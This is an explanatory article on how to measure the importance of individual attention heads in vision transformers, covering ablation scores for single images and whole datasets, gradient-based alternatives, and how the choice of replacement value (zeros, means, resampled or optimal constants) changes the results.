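# Attention head importance in vision transformers: for a single image and over a whole dataset

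## Attention heads in a vision transformer and what it means to remove one

A vision transformer is a neural network that recognises what is in a picture by dividing it into small squares and passing information between them through units called attention heads. A model of ordinary size has more than a hundred heads, and training leaves no record of what each one does. A common way to measure a head's importance is to switch it off in the trained model, run the model again and compare the outputs. Researchers can do this for a single picture or a whole dataset, and the head that matters most for one picture may not matter much across the dataset.

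The vision transformer goes back to *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), which applied the transformer, until then used mainly for text, to images with as few changes as possible. The smallest of the paper's three models, ViT-Base, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 in total. The two larger models have 384 and 512 heads. The 12-by-12 layout is still in common use. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) lists it for both ViT-Base and the Base version of DINOv2, a later model trained on images without labels.

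### From pixels to 197 tokens

The most common version of ViT-Base cuts a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which gives 14 rows of 14 patches, or 196 in all. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A learned linear map turns these numbers into a vector called a token, a term from language models, where tokens stand for words or pieces of words. The vector also has length 768, but this match is a coincidence, since ViT-Large turns the same patch into 1,024 numbers.

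The model adds a CLS token, short for "class", to the 196 patch tokens. It starts as the same learned vector for every image, so any information it holds about the image at the end has come from the patches. The classifier uses only this token. The model also adds a learned position vector to every token, because otherwise nothing would distinguish a patch of sky at the top left from an identical patch at the bottom right.

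The photograph is now a table with 197 rows and 768 columns, and it keeps that shape through all 12 layers. In each layer, attention first moves information between rows, then a small two-layer network, the MLP, processes each row separately. Each step computes an update and adds it to the table, so the table is a running total of everything the layers have contributed so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a study of language models, calls this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model uses a final linear layer to turn the CLS row into one score per class, then converts the scores into probabilities.

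### What one head computes

The 12 heads of a layer all start from the same table and work in parallel, each with its own weights. From every token a head makes three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value, each of length d = 768 / 12 = 64. Stacked up for all 197 tokens, these form three matrices Q, K and V of 197 rows and 64 columns, and the head computes

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

and outputs AV.

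The product QKᵀ is a 197 by 197 table of scores. The score in row i and column j is large when the query of token i points the same way as the key of token j. Dividing by √64 = 8 keeps the scores in a moderate range, and the softmax then turns each row into positive weights that sum to one. These attention weights form the matrix A. Row i of the output AV is the average of all 197 value vectors, weighted by row i of A. If the CLS row of A has 0.9 in the column of one patch, then the head's output for the CLS token is mostly that patch's value vector.

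A head moves information between tokens. The matrix A determines which tokens the information comes from and which it goes to, while the weights that produce the values determine what information is moved. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two things are separable. Heads in the same layer can differ a great deal in where they attend. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads in the lowest layers already attend to most of the image, while others attend to patches close to the query patch.

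The CLS token's row of A, without the token's weight on itself, has 196 weights. These weights form a 14-by-14 grid that can be laid over the photograph as a heat map. *Investigating Vision Transformer representations* (Gosthipaty and Paul, 2022) includes runnable code that does this for each of the 12 heads in a model's last layer.

A heat map shows where a head collects information, but not how much the classification depends on that information. A head could put all its attention weight on the bird and still produce output that the later layers barely use. Measuring a head's importance therefore requires removing it and checking how the classification changes.

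### Why a head comes out without retraining

In the standard description of the attention step, the model sets the 12 head outputs side by side, which gives a 197 by 768 table again, and multiplies this table by a 768 by 768 output matrix W. The multiplication appears to mix all the heads together, which makes removing one seem difficult.

It doesn't, or at least not inseparably. Cut W into 12 horizontal strips of 64 rows, one for each head. Then, writing H₁ to H₁₂ for the head outputs,

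[H₁, H₂, …, H₁₂] W = H₁W₁ + H₂W₂ + … + H₁₂W₁₂.

Elhage and colleagues use this identity for language models, but it is matrix algebra, so it also holds when the tokens are patches. The attention step adds a sum of 12 terms (plus a constant) to the running total, and removing a head means leaving out its term. The table still has 197 rows and 768 columns, so the rest of the network runs as before, with the same weights.

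Ablating a head means canceling its contribution while leaving the rest of the trained model fixed. In *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) set the head's attention matrix A to zero, which makes AV zero, so the head contributes nothing. They remove one head at a time, as Michel, Levy and Neubig did with language models in 2019. Another option is to replace the head's output with an average output, and the choice of method affects the result.

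Removing a head changes what later parts of the network compute. The other 11 heads in its layer are unaffected, since they read the table as it stood before the attention step. The MLP of that layer reads the altered table, and so does every later layer, where all the heads form new queries, keys and values from it. Removing a head from the first layer therefore changes the input of 132 other heads, while removing one from the last layer changes the input of none. Because the later steps are not linear, the new class probabilities cannot be calculated by subtracting something from the old ones. One has to run the model again for each removed head, which for a single image means one intact run and 144 ablated ones. Li and colleagues used 1,000 images, which meant 144,000 ablated runs for one model, and they computed the scores in advance because the job can take hours.

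Each of these interventions involves a small fraction of the model's weights. A head of ViT-Base has 4 × 768 × 64 = 196,608 weights, excluding biases, or roughly 0.2% of the model's 86 million.

### What a removal is evidence of

Suppose the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.80, and removing one head lowers this to 0.30. The image and all the other weights are the same, so removing the head caused the drop. This shows that the model as trained, with the other 143 heads in place, depends on this head for this image. A small change is harder to interpret because heads in later layers may compensate for the missing one.

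Measuring the effect of removing a head does not show what the head computes. For a photograph of a macaw, Li and colleagues found that removing head 4 of layer 0 (they count from zero) pushed the correct class out of the model's top five predictions. They learned the reason only by inspecting the head's attention weights, which showed that every patch attended almost entirely to itself. Yang, Liu and Nie (2026) describe the same limit for video models in *Beyond Head Importance*, writing that ablation identifies the heads a model relies on but offers "limited insight into the computations" behind their contributions.

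Experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that a head's importance depends not only on the head but also on what the network does next with its output. In V-JEPA, a video transformer with 384 heads, they measured how much removing a head changed the representation right after the attention step. That change was almost uncorrelated with the head's importance rank (−0.05, where a negative sign means that bigger changes go with more important heads). Measured after the MLP of the same layer, the correlation was stronger but still weak, at −0.21. When they switched off a layer's MLP and ranked the layer's heads again, some heads changed rank substantially. They scored heads by removing a random quarter of them at a time, over 3,000 trials, so the figures may not carry over to single removals in image models, though the general point probably does.

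Ablation also doesn't show how well the model would do if it were trained further after losing heads. Gabetni, Curci and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers*. Their ViT-Base correctly classified 80.67% of test images from ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They removed heads by two rules, at first without further training. Accuracy fell to 66.46% under a rule that estimates each head's effect on the training loss, and to 73.61% under a rule that searches for a subnetwork good at both classification and spotting unfamiliar images. They then fine-tuned models that kept 8 of the 12 heads per layer, and accuracy returned to 80.68% and 80.22%. Fine-tuning recovered almost all the lost accuracy, and the second rule, which had led by seven points, ended up very slightly behind.

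More drastic cuts have had similar results. In *Interpretability-Guided Soft Pruning of Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Książek, Suszyński and colleagues (2026) kept 24 of the 144 heads of a DINOv2 model unchanged and trained the other parameters to imitate the original. The pruned model reached 80.58% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 84.14% for the full model. With six heads it reached 72.97%, even though at least six of its 12 layers had no attention heads left. Yang and colleagues removed the more important half of the heads in V-JEPA, a video model, and recovered part of the lost performance by retraining only the MLPs.

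Training a model from scratch with a different number of heads is even less like removing a head from a trained model. *Leaner Transformers* (2025) reports that variants of ViT-Base with fewer layers and more than 12 heads per layer beat the original on ImageNet, with 61.2 to 67.4 million parameters instead of 86.6 million. This result is useful for designing a network, but it doesn't show whether a particular head in an existing network is doing anything.

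### One image or thousands

Even within these limits, we can't say how much a head matters without specifying which images we mean. Two of the photographs that Li and colleagues examined illustrate this, both with head 9 of layer 11, the last layer.

The first photograph belongs to the class "overskirt", but the model's top two predictions are kinds of fence. Removing the head sharply raises the probability of "overskirt". The attention weights suggest why, since in this head the CLS token attends strongly to the fence in the background. In the second photograph, which the model correctly labels "sunglass", the CLS token attends through the same head to the person's face, and removing the head sharply lowers the probability of "sunglass". Removing the head therefore helps the model on the first image and hurts it on the second, and both results are equally sound.

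Li and colleagues built a tool for exploring vision transformers that shows a head's importance in two ways. A head's *local* importance is its score on one selected image. Its *global* importance summarises its scores over all images, displayed as an average and the spread around it. "Local" here does not refer to whether a head attends to nearby patches. They begin their paper by asking how important individual heads are and whether that importance is consistent across images. The second question requires the distinction between local and global importance.

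The choice between local scores, which cover a single image, and an average over a dataset depends on the purpose. Explaining why the model classified the overskirt photograph as a fence requires the local scores for that photograph. An average over a thousand other pictures could easily hide the one head responsible, particularly if that head is usually useful.

Somebody who wants a smaller model has to choose which heads to delete once, before knowing what images the model will process. A head that hurts the result on one image may be worth keeping because it helps on many others. Cutting DINOv2 from 144 heads to 24 reduced the computation per image from 46.33 to 32.17 billion operations, and Książek and colleagues note that latency, memory and energy matter when models run on small devices. A global score is the natural place to start when choosing heads, but it isn't enough on its own,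 since Gabetni and colleagues found that frozen models were a poor guide to fine-tuned ones. For anyone who plans to retrain after pruning, a ranking from ablation is a first guess.

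## The importance of a head for one image

Li and colleagues measure how much a head matters for one image by removing it and comparing the model before and after. They compute four of these leave-one-out scores for every head on every image. Two compare the model's final probabilities, and two compare the output of the attention layer that contains the head. They use several scores because the probability of the correct class is only one of a thousand probabilities, and removing a head can also change a great deal inside the network without changing the answer.

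### Comparing the final probabilities

Let P be the list of class probabilities from the intact model and P′ the list from the model without the head. The probability drop is

P(true class) − P′(true class).

A positive value means the head helped the model towards the right answer on this image. A negative value means the model does better without the head, as with the overskirt photograph. Calculating the score requires the true label, so unlabelled photographs can't be scored.

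The sign is useful for changing the model as well as explaining it. *V-SEAM* (2025), a study of models that take both images and text, also scores a head by the change in probability after masking it. It calls heads "positive" if masking them lowers the probability most on examples the model gets right, and "negative" if masking them raises it most on examples the model gets wrong. It then amplifies the positive heads and weakens the negative ones.

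The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the whole lists. Take their average, M = (P + P′)/2, and measure how far each list is from it:

JSD = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ P′ ln(P′/M),

where the sums run over the classes. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The score is 0 if removing the head changes none of the probabilities, and it can never exceed ln 2, about 0.693. It is never negative and does not need the true label.

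The probability drop can be zero when the divergence is not. Suppose there are three classes, the first is the true one, and removing a head changes the probabilities from (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) to (0.70, 0.05, 0.25). The probability drop is 0.70 − 0.70 = 0. The average of the two lists is (0.70, 0.125, 0.175), and the two sums in the formula are about 0.038 and 0.043, so the divergence is about 0.041 nats. Removing the head doesn't change the model's confidence in the true class, but it changes which wrong class comes second.

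With the same numbers, the probability drop is 0.15 if the second class is the true one and −0.15 if the third is, but the divergence is 0.041 whichever class is the true one. Swapping P and P′ also leaves the divergence unchanged, so a head whose removal lowers the true class's probability from 0.80 to 0.40 can have exactly the same divergence as a head whose removal raises it from 0.40 to 0.80. Ranking heads by divergence alone will therefore mix helpful and harmful heads at the top.

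On a misclassified image, though, the divergence is often the more informative score. Suppose the model gives 0.90 to a wrong class and 0.02 to the right one. A single head could be responsible for most of that 0.90, and if removing it moves the probability to some other wrong class, the probability drop is still close to zero. Such images are common in the data of Li and colleagues, who drew half of their 20 classes from those the model predicts worst. (The probability drop can also be small when the model is nearly certain of the right answer, because a probability close to 1 has to fall a long way in the model's raw scores before it visibly moves.)

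### Comparing the output of the layer

The experts who worked with Li and colleagues had noticed that removing a head could change its layer's output considerably but barely change the final probabilities, since heads in later layers may compensate. The other two scores therefore measure the change in the layer's output. They use z, the table that the attention step produces before the model adds it to the running total. The table has one row per token. For each row, the cosine distance between the versions with and without the head is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite.

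The CLS score is this distance for the CLS row. The patch score is the average distance over the 196 patch rows. Both are unsigned and can be computed without a label. A high value means that the head strongly influences the direction of its layer's update, whether or not the classification depends on it.

The distance depends only on the direction of the update, not its length. Suppose the other heads in the layer together contribute the two-dimensional vector (3, 0) to the CLS token. If the head contributes (0, 3), removing it turns the update by 45 degrees and the distance is about 0.29. If the head contributes (3, 0), removing it halves the update and the distance is 0. A head that contributes in the same direction as the other heads can therefore supply half of the layer's update and still have a score of zero.

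The measure also doesn't account for the size of the update relative to the running total. If the update is small, a large change in its direction may barely alter the token passed to the next step. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the change after the update was added to the running total, but that measure barely tracked importance either.

In the last layer, the patch score is irrelevant to the classification, because the classifier uses only the CLS token and no further attention step follows. A head in layer 11 could have the highest patch score in the model through its effect on 196 tokens that the model doesn't use afterwards. In earlier layers, a change to the patches can still affect the classification, because later heads may carry it to the CLS token.

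### Removing part of a head

Li and colleagues also remove parts of a head, which they call partial pruning. The attention matrix A has 197 × 197 = 38,809 entries, which fall into four regions:

- CLS to CLS, a single entry: the weight that the CLS token gives to itself.
- CLS to patches, 196 entries: the weights with which the CLS token collects content from the image.
- Patches to CLS, 196 entries: the weights with which the patches collect content from the CLS token.
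- Patches to patches, the remaining 38,416 entries.

Li and colleagues treat the two regions that link the CLS token with the patches as one. To find out where a head's importance comes from, they set one or more regions to zero, run the model again and compute the same score as for the whole head. Each computation took about 0.6 seconds on their graphics card, fast enough to do on demand. The regions' effects need not add up to the whole head's effect, because the rest of the network is not linear.

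It matters that the zeros go in after the softmax, because the remaining weights then keep their values and the row sums to less than one. Studies of vision-language models commonly use another method, attention knockout. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as adding minus infinity to the scores before the softmax. The softmax then distributes the full weight among the remaining tokens. Suppose the CLS token gives 0.95 of its weight to itself and 0.05 to the patches. Setting the CLS-to-CLS entry to zero after the softmax leaves the patches with 0.05. Blocking the same entry before the softmax gives them 1, so besides removing the CLS token's own contribution, it makes the head bring in twenty times as much patch content as before.

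### The macaw

The macaw photograph shows what partial pruning can add. Li and colleagues mapped their 1,000 images, placing those with similar scores across the 144 heads close together. They noticed clusters of images for which particular heads were very important, and picked the macaw at random from one of these clusters. Heads 4 and 9 of layer 0 and head 5 of layer 11 stood out for it.

Head 4 of layer 0 is the one whose removal pushes "macaw" out of the top five predictions. In partial pruning, the probability of "macaw" falls only when Li and colleagues set the patches-to-patches region to zero. Removing the entries that involve the CLS token has little impact. The researchers also measured how each head spreads a patch's attention over the patch itself, the ring of patches around it, the next ring and so on. Head 4 had the most concentrated attention of all the heads on this image,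 with patches attending almost entirely to themselves.

If every patch attends only to itself, the patch part of A is close to the identity matrix, so AV is close to V and each patch gets back roughly its own value vector. Attention heads are supposedly for moving information between patches, but this head moves almost none and works more like an extra linear layer that processes each patch separately. Li and colleagues suggest that such a head is useful early on because the model should not overlook details at that stage. This is a reasonable guess, but the ablation doesn't test it.

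The importance of head 9 comes from the CLS-to-CLS region, a single entry out of 38,809. In layer 0, the learned CLS token and its value vector in this head are still the same for every photograph. Since the CLS token attends mostly to itself, the head must add nearly the same vector to it whether the photograph shows a macaw or a fence. Removing the head therefore takes away hardly any information about the bird, but it also removes a nearly constant vector that the later layers were trained with.

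Only head 5 of layer 11 has an attention map that looks like an explanation of the answer. The head's importance comes from the entries that link the CLS token with the patches. Li and colleagues considered both directions and found hardly any attention from the patches to the CLS token. That attention could not have affected the classification in the last layer, where only the CLS token's own row matters. The weight in that row falls on four groups of patches, which cover the macaw's blue wings.

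One expert who tried the tool first thought these three heads were the only important ones for the macaw, then realised that this was misleading because the scores come from removing one head at a time. A head that matters only when another is missing would not appear important.

### Attention weight is not importance

Lall and Liu (2025) measure a head's importance from its attention weights, which the model computes for every image anyway, instead of by ablation. Their paper, *Eyes on Target*, is about detecting objects in first-person video with the help of eye tracking. They define a head's importance as its average attention score over all pairs of patches, averaged again over the dataset. They cite Li and colleagues and use the same symbol as for the probability drop, but their formula doesn't involve removing anything.

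With ordinary attention weights, this definition cannot distinguish heads. If there are L patches and no other tokens, each of the L rows of A sums to 1, so the average over all pairs is

(1/L²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ = (1/L²) × L = 1/L.

For 196 patches, this is about 0.005 for every head and every image, whether the head spreads its attention evenly or concentrates it on a single patch.

Lall and Liu also describe a CLS token, which the average leaves out. If the patches give it a share c of their attention on average, the value becomes (1 − c)/L. One head can then have a higher value than another only if its patches attend less to the CLS token, and the value still cannot exceed 1/L.

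Lall and Liu report values between 0.41 and 0.68 for three heads. An average of softmax weights could reach 0.41 only with one or two patches, and 0.68 only with one, so the values must come from a different calculation. The paper's text mentions a softmax, but its formula for A gives only the raw score, the product of query and key divided by √d, and perhaps the code also omitted the softmax.

Averaging the raw scores would not solve the problem, because the softmax depends only on the differences within a row. For example, the scores (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) produce identical attention weights, although their averages are 2 and 12. Two heads could therefore behave identically and have very different "importance". Lall and Liu also add a gaze term to the scores, and since that term is always positive, it would raise a raw average even if nothing else in the model changed. In their results,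 the importance of two heads rose, from 0.56 to 0.68 and from 0.41 to 0.54, and that of a third fell from 0.65 to 0.62. These changes do not show that the detector came to depend more or less on any of the three heads.

Even a better summary of A, such as how concentrated the weights are, would leave out V, which also determines the head's output, AV. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) made this point about transformers for language and proposed measuring the length of each value vector after multiplying it by its attention weight. For example, a token with weight 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09, while a token with weight 0.1 and a value vector of length 5 contributes one of length 0.5, more than five times as long.

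Direction matters too, since long vectors can cancel each other out. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, multiply three factors: the attention weight, the length of the token's value vector (after the output matrix) relative to the length of the layer's output, and the cosine of the angle between that vector and the output. The products sum to one over all heads and tokens, and a negative product means that the token's vector points partly against the layer's output. They tested this on four language models by deleting tokens in the order of importance each measure gave and checking how much worse the models predicted text. Of the four measures they compared, raw attention weights performed worst and the full product performed best.

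These tests concern tokens, but adding up the products for all of a head's tokens gives that head's share of the layer's output. This signed score requires no labels or ablation, and it would have identified the head in the earlier example that supplied half of the update without changing its direction. Like the cosine scores, it covers only the layer's output and doesn't show how that output affects the classifier's prediction.

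Some heads in vision transformers attend strongly to a token but take almost nothing from it. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) examines heads that send much of their attention to one token, the "sink". Some heads did this on nearly 80% of inputs, while heads next to them never did. In one group, mostly in the early and middle layers, the sink's value vector had less than a fifth of the normal length, so the head added almost nothing to the running total. Replacing that vector with zero made little difference to the patches in the final layer. Giving it an ordinary value disrupted them, and so did removing the attention to the sink, presumably because the weight then had to go to tokens with larger value vectors. An attention map of such a head would show a bright spot at the sink, even though the head adds almost nothing from that token.

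(A smaller group in the deeper layers also has sinks, but with value vectors of normal length, and these heads send roughly the same update to many tokens. So a bright spot on one token doesn't prove that a head is idle either.)

Kim and colleagues directly tested whether a head's attention to the image predicts its importance, but in vision-language models rather than image classifiers. They showed the models photographs with one main object and asked them to name it. For each photograph, they ablated many different sets of heads and fitted a linear model to estimate each head's contribution to the answer. The contributions did not correlate significantly with how strongly the heads attended to the image. In the LLaVA models, heads in the early layers attended strongly to the image but contributed little. Attention was a better guide to which parts of the image mattered. In LLaVA-1.5-7B,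 the attention that image tokens received had a correlation of 0.70 with their estimated contribution.

Two heads with the same kind of attention pattern can differ in importance. Li and colleagues looked for heads that resembled head 4 of layer 0 on the macaw and found two in which the patches also attend mainly to themselves, but these heads were not important. They attributed this to weaker self-attention in the two heads, which also varied more from image to image. That may be the whole explanation, but they did not compare the heads' value vectors, and the attention maps don't rule out a difference there.

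Attention patterns contain some information about a head's importance. Yang and colleagues measured the importance of the heads in their video model over a dataset, then tried to predict it from ten properties, including several features of the attention weights. Heads that attend to nearby positions tended to be more important. Even the best combination of properties gave predictions that were only modestly correlated with the measured ranking.

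### Scores from gradients

A gradient takes much less computation than a full set of leave-one-out scores. One forward and one backward pass through the model give, for all the heads at once, the rate at which an output would change if any internal number changed slightly.

*GMAR* (2025), short for Gradient-Driven Multi-Head Attention Rollout, uses gradients to weight the heads of a vision transformer for a single image. It computes the gradient of the predicted class's logit (the class score before conversion to a probability) with respect to the attention layers. It then splits the gradient by head and reduces each head's part, G, to one number, either the sum of absolute values, Σ|G|, or the square root of the sum of squares, √ΣG². Finally, it divides each head's number by the total over the heads so that the weights sum to one.

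Like the Jensen-Shannon divergence, these weights have no sign and need no label. They refer to the predicted class, so on a misclassified image they measure the heads' influence on the wrong answer. They are also relative. Doubling every gradient would leave them unchanged, so they can't show whether the prediction depends strongly on a few heads or barely depends on any.

More importantly, a gradient describes a small change, and removing a head is usually a large one. What the removal does depends on the gradient and on how much the head was contributing in the first place. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, include both factors in a score for language models. They multiply the head's output by a switch ξ, which is 1 for an intact head and 0 for a removed one, and take the derivative of the loss L (the model's error on the example) with respect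 to the switch. For one example, the chain rule gives

|∂L/∂ξ| = |outputᵀ · ∂L/∂output|.

This is a linear estimate of how much the loss would change if the head were removed by moving its switch from 1 to 0. It can be wrong when the loss does not change linearly with the switch.

Weights based on the gradient alone can rank heads in the wrong order. For example, suppose two heads each output a single number, with the first having an output of 0.01 and a gradient of 5, and the second an output of 2 and a gradient of 1. On the straight-line estimate, removing the first changes the result by 0.05 and removing the second changes it by 2, but the gradient-only weights would be 5/6 for the first and 1/6 for the second. Heads that attend mostly to a sink with a tiny value vector may be misranked this way, because they contribute almost nothing but the result might still be sensitive to their outputs.

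*Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (2026) partly fixes this. One part of its head weights is the size of the gradient times the attention weight, summed over all pairs of tokens. The method sets a head to zero if this sum is below a chosen fraction of the largest sum in the layer. The formula includes the attention weights but not the value vectors, so a head that attends strongly to a token with little information may keep too much weight.

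GMAR uses its head weights to build a heat map of the image, and its experiments measure the quality of that map, so whether the weights agree with ablation is an open question. The confidence of a ViT-Large fine-tuned on small images from 200 classes fell by 25.78% on average when the model received only the regions highlighted by attention rollout, an older method that treats all heads alike. With GMAR's maps it fell by 23.93% or 22.13%, depending on how the method sums the gradients. These smaller drops suggest that GMAR's weights are better than equal weights for drawing maps. However, Grad-CAM, which doesn't weight heads, did better than both versions of GMAR on two of the paper's four measures.

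Gradients can also produce signed, additive scores. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, accumulate gradients along a straight line from a baseline input to the real one. The contributions sum exactly to the difference between the two outputs. One of their examples is a tiny network that computes a + b − ab. At a = b = 1 the output is 1, and it remains 1 if either input alone drops to zero, so leave-one-out scores are zero for both. Along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the gradient for each input falls steadily from 1 to 0 and averages ½, so each input receives half of the credit. A different baseline would give different contributions. Ablation also depends on a baseline, because something has to replace the head, even if it is only zeros.

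## What takes the place of a removed head

Leaving a head's term out of the sum is the same as replacing its output with zeros. The replacement could equally be the head's average output or its output on another image. The choice can change which of two heads is rated more important.

Suppose two heads each output a single number. On two images, head A outputs 5.1 and 4.9, while head B outputs 2 and −2. Replacing the outputs with zero changes A's by about 5 and B's by 2, so A looks more important. But A's average over the two images is 5 and B's is 0, so replacing each output with the head's average changes A's by only 0.1 and B's by 2, which makes B look more important. Using each head's output from the other image changes A's by 0.2 and B's by 4, a wider gap.

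These are shifts in the heads' outputs. The effect on the class probabilities also depends on the later layers, but if those layers are about equally sensitive to both heads, the importance ranking reverses as well.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of language models trained to reason, splits a head's output into its mean over a reference dataset and the deviation from that mean on the current input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Head A's output consists almost entirely of the mean, and head B's consists entirely of the deviation.

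### Four replacements

Zero ablation measures what happens if the head contributes nothing. It is the simplest option because it needs no images other than the one being scored. Li and colleagues apply it by setting the attention matrix to zero, and *SHViT* (Yun and Ro, 2024) sets head outputs to zero in two small vision transformers, DeiT and Swin.

The zeros have to go in before the output matrix W mixes the heads. The table still has 768 columns afterwards, so code that zeroes 64 of them at that point runs without an error, but it removes part of every head's contribution. This mistake can occur with both text and image models. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found it in existing code for GPT-2 small, a language model that also has 12 layers of 12 heads. The faulty scores had a correlation of 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two lists of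 the five most important heads had no head in common.

Mean ablation replaces the head's output with an average, so that the output is the same for every image. One version takes a separate average at each token position, as Li and Janson (2024) do for language models in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. The other takes a single average over images and positions together, as Yang and colleagues do in their video study.

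Separate averages for each position preserve information about position that a pooled average removes. For example, a head might write 1 to every patch in the top half of the image and −1 to every patch in the bottom half, whatever the image shows. Separate averages reproduce its output exactly, so its score is zero. The pooled average is 0, so using it removes the distinction between top and bottom. Pooling is also poorly suited to the CLS token, since the average mostly reflects what the head writes to the 196 patches.

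Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on a different, randomly chosen image. It measures the effect of the head supplying information about the wrong image. The score depends on which image is drawn, so a stable score requires many draws. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), a study of language models, gets its replacements with little computation by shifting outputs from one input to another within a batch of 25.

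Wrong information can do more damage than missing information. Li and Janson call the loss of information "deletion" and the insertion of misleading information "spoofing". In their example, a model has two possible inputs and two labels, and relies on one component to tell the inputs apart. If the model loses this information, it should give each label a probability of 0.5. Measured as the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original prediction, this is a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. If the component instead supplies its output for the other input, the model becomes certain of the wrong label and the loss is infinite.

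To keep spoofing to a minimum, Li and Janson replace the output with the constant that does the least harm:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(X, a), M(X))].

Here M(X) is the intact model's output on input X, M(X, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, L is the loss between the two, and E is the average over a dataset. This optimal ablation measures how well the model could reproduce its own predictions if that component gave it no information about the input.

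No replacement that ignores the input can have a lower average loss than a*. By definition, a* is the best fixed value, and the expected loss of a randomly drawn value is an average of the losses of fixed values, which can't be lower than the smallest of them. Finding a* takes a search, though. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the mean and runs gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps. The mean is already the best constant in the simplest case, where the model's output depends linearly on the component, with the same weights for every input, and the loss is a squared distance.

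The constant has to be fitted on a dataset, even when the aim is to explain one image. Fitting it to that image alone would return the head's own output, and every head would score zero. The "optimal" constant is also guaranteed to be best only on average, so zeros may do less harm on a particular photograph.

All four replacements ignore the current image, but some other methods don't. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) ablates heads in the image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, by altering only their attention weights. Each head still multiplies these weights by value vectors computed from the image, so some information about the image can get through.

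### A local score that depends on other images

With zero ablation, a head's score for a photograph depends only on the model and the photograph. With mean ablation it also depends on the reference images, even though it is still a local score.

Head B writes 2 on the first image. With the original two images as the reference set, its average is 0, so mean ablation shifts its output on the first image by 2. Adding two more images on which B also writes 2 raises the average to 1 and reduces the shift to 1. If B writes 2 on every reference image, the shift is 0. The first image and the model stay the same in all three cases.

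A mean-ablation score therefore measures how much the prediction depends on the difference between this image and the reference images. For example, a head might respond to feathers in the macaw photograph from the previous section. If the reference set is a mixture of ImageNet photographs, the head's average output contains little of the feather signal, so mean ablation removes most of that signal from the macaw. If the reference set contains only birds, the average includes the signal, so it remains after ablation. The first score would show whether the head helps to distinguish a macaw from things in general, and the second whether it helps to distinguish a macaw from other birds. Both scores are valid, but comparing them would be a mistake because they measure different things.

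*Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) replaces a removed head's output with its average over all the images in the evaluation set. This keeps the head's average effect and removes whatever is specific to an image, but dropping some images from the set would change the scores of the others.

The scored image can also be part of its own reference set. With n reference images, including the scored one, the shift is (1 − 1/n) times the distance from the average of the others. In the two-image example this halves the shifts, from 0.2 to 0.1 for A and from 4 to 2 for B. With 1,000 images the effect is negligible, though it could matter for an average over a rare class. Li and Janson faced an extreme case in text. Only the longest prompt in a dataset has a token in the last position, so the average there is that prompt's own output. They pooled the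 late positions to avoid this.

Resampled outputs and optimal constants also depend on the reference images, so a local score from any of these methods is incomplete without a description of those images.

### The off-distribution objection

The usual objection to zero ablation is that it puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero "an arbitrary value to the model", and there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. Head A adds about 5 on every image, and training has fitted the later layers to that. If the 5 disappears, those layers may produce nonsense, and the head gets a high importance score even though it carries hardly any information about the image.

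*Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) illustrates this argument, which it credits to the researcher Neel Nanda, with the example of a head that always adds 100. The paper therefore used mean ablation on the first-layer heads of a small transformer trained on number sequences. The mean squared error rose only from 0.0001 to 0.0002, which suggests that the outputs of these heads barely depend on the input. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) cuts a model down to the parts needed for one task. The reduced model needed more components to perform well when the discarded parts were replaced with zeros than when they were replaced with means.

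A model can depend on a constant. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied a few numbers in the running total that are thousands of times larger than the typical one and hardly vary with the input. When they set four of these numbers to zero at one early layer of the language model LLaMA2-7B, average accuracy on five tasks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they set the same numbers to their means instead, accuracy was 68.94%.

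Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in a large CLIP vision transformer. Setting the two largest activations at layer 13 to zero significantly reduced accuracy on ImageNet, but setting them to their means made a negligible difference. They also tested a version of DINOv2 with four "register" tokens, which are extra learned tokens that the classifier doesn't use. When they fixed the registers to their average values at every layer, accuracy went from 84.8% to 85.0% for the Base model and from 86.3% to 86.2% for the Large one.

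These experiments changed individual activations and tokens, not head outputs, but the lesson also applies to heads. Mean ablation would give a score near zero to a component that the model collapses without. Head 9 of layer 0 is probably a mild example, because it adds nearly the same vector to the CLS token for every photograph. Replacing its output with an average taken separately at the CLS position would preserve that vector, so most of the importance that Li and colleagues measured for the macaw would disappear.

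Whether the score should ignore the constant part of a head's output depends on what the score is for. A constant can't explain why the model called this picture a macaw and another a fence. It is also easy to keep after pruning, since an engineer could delete head A and add 5 to the constant that the attention step already contains. But someone who wants to know what breaks when a head stops working needs the zero-ablation score.

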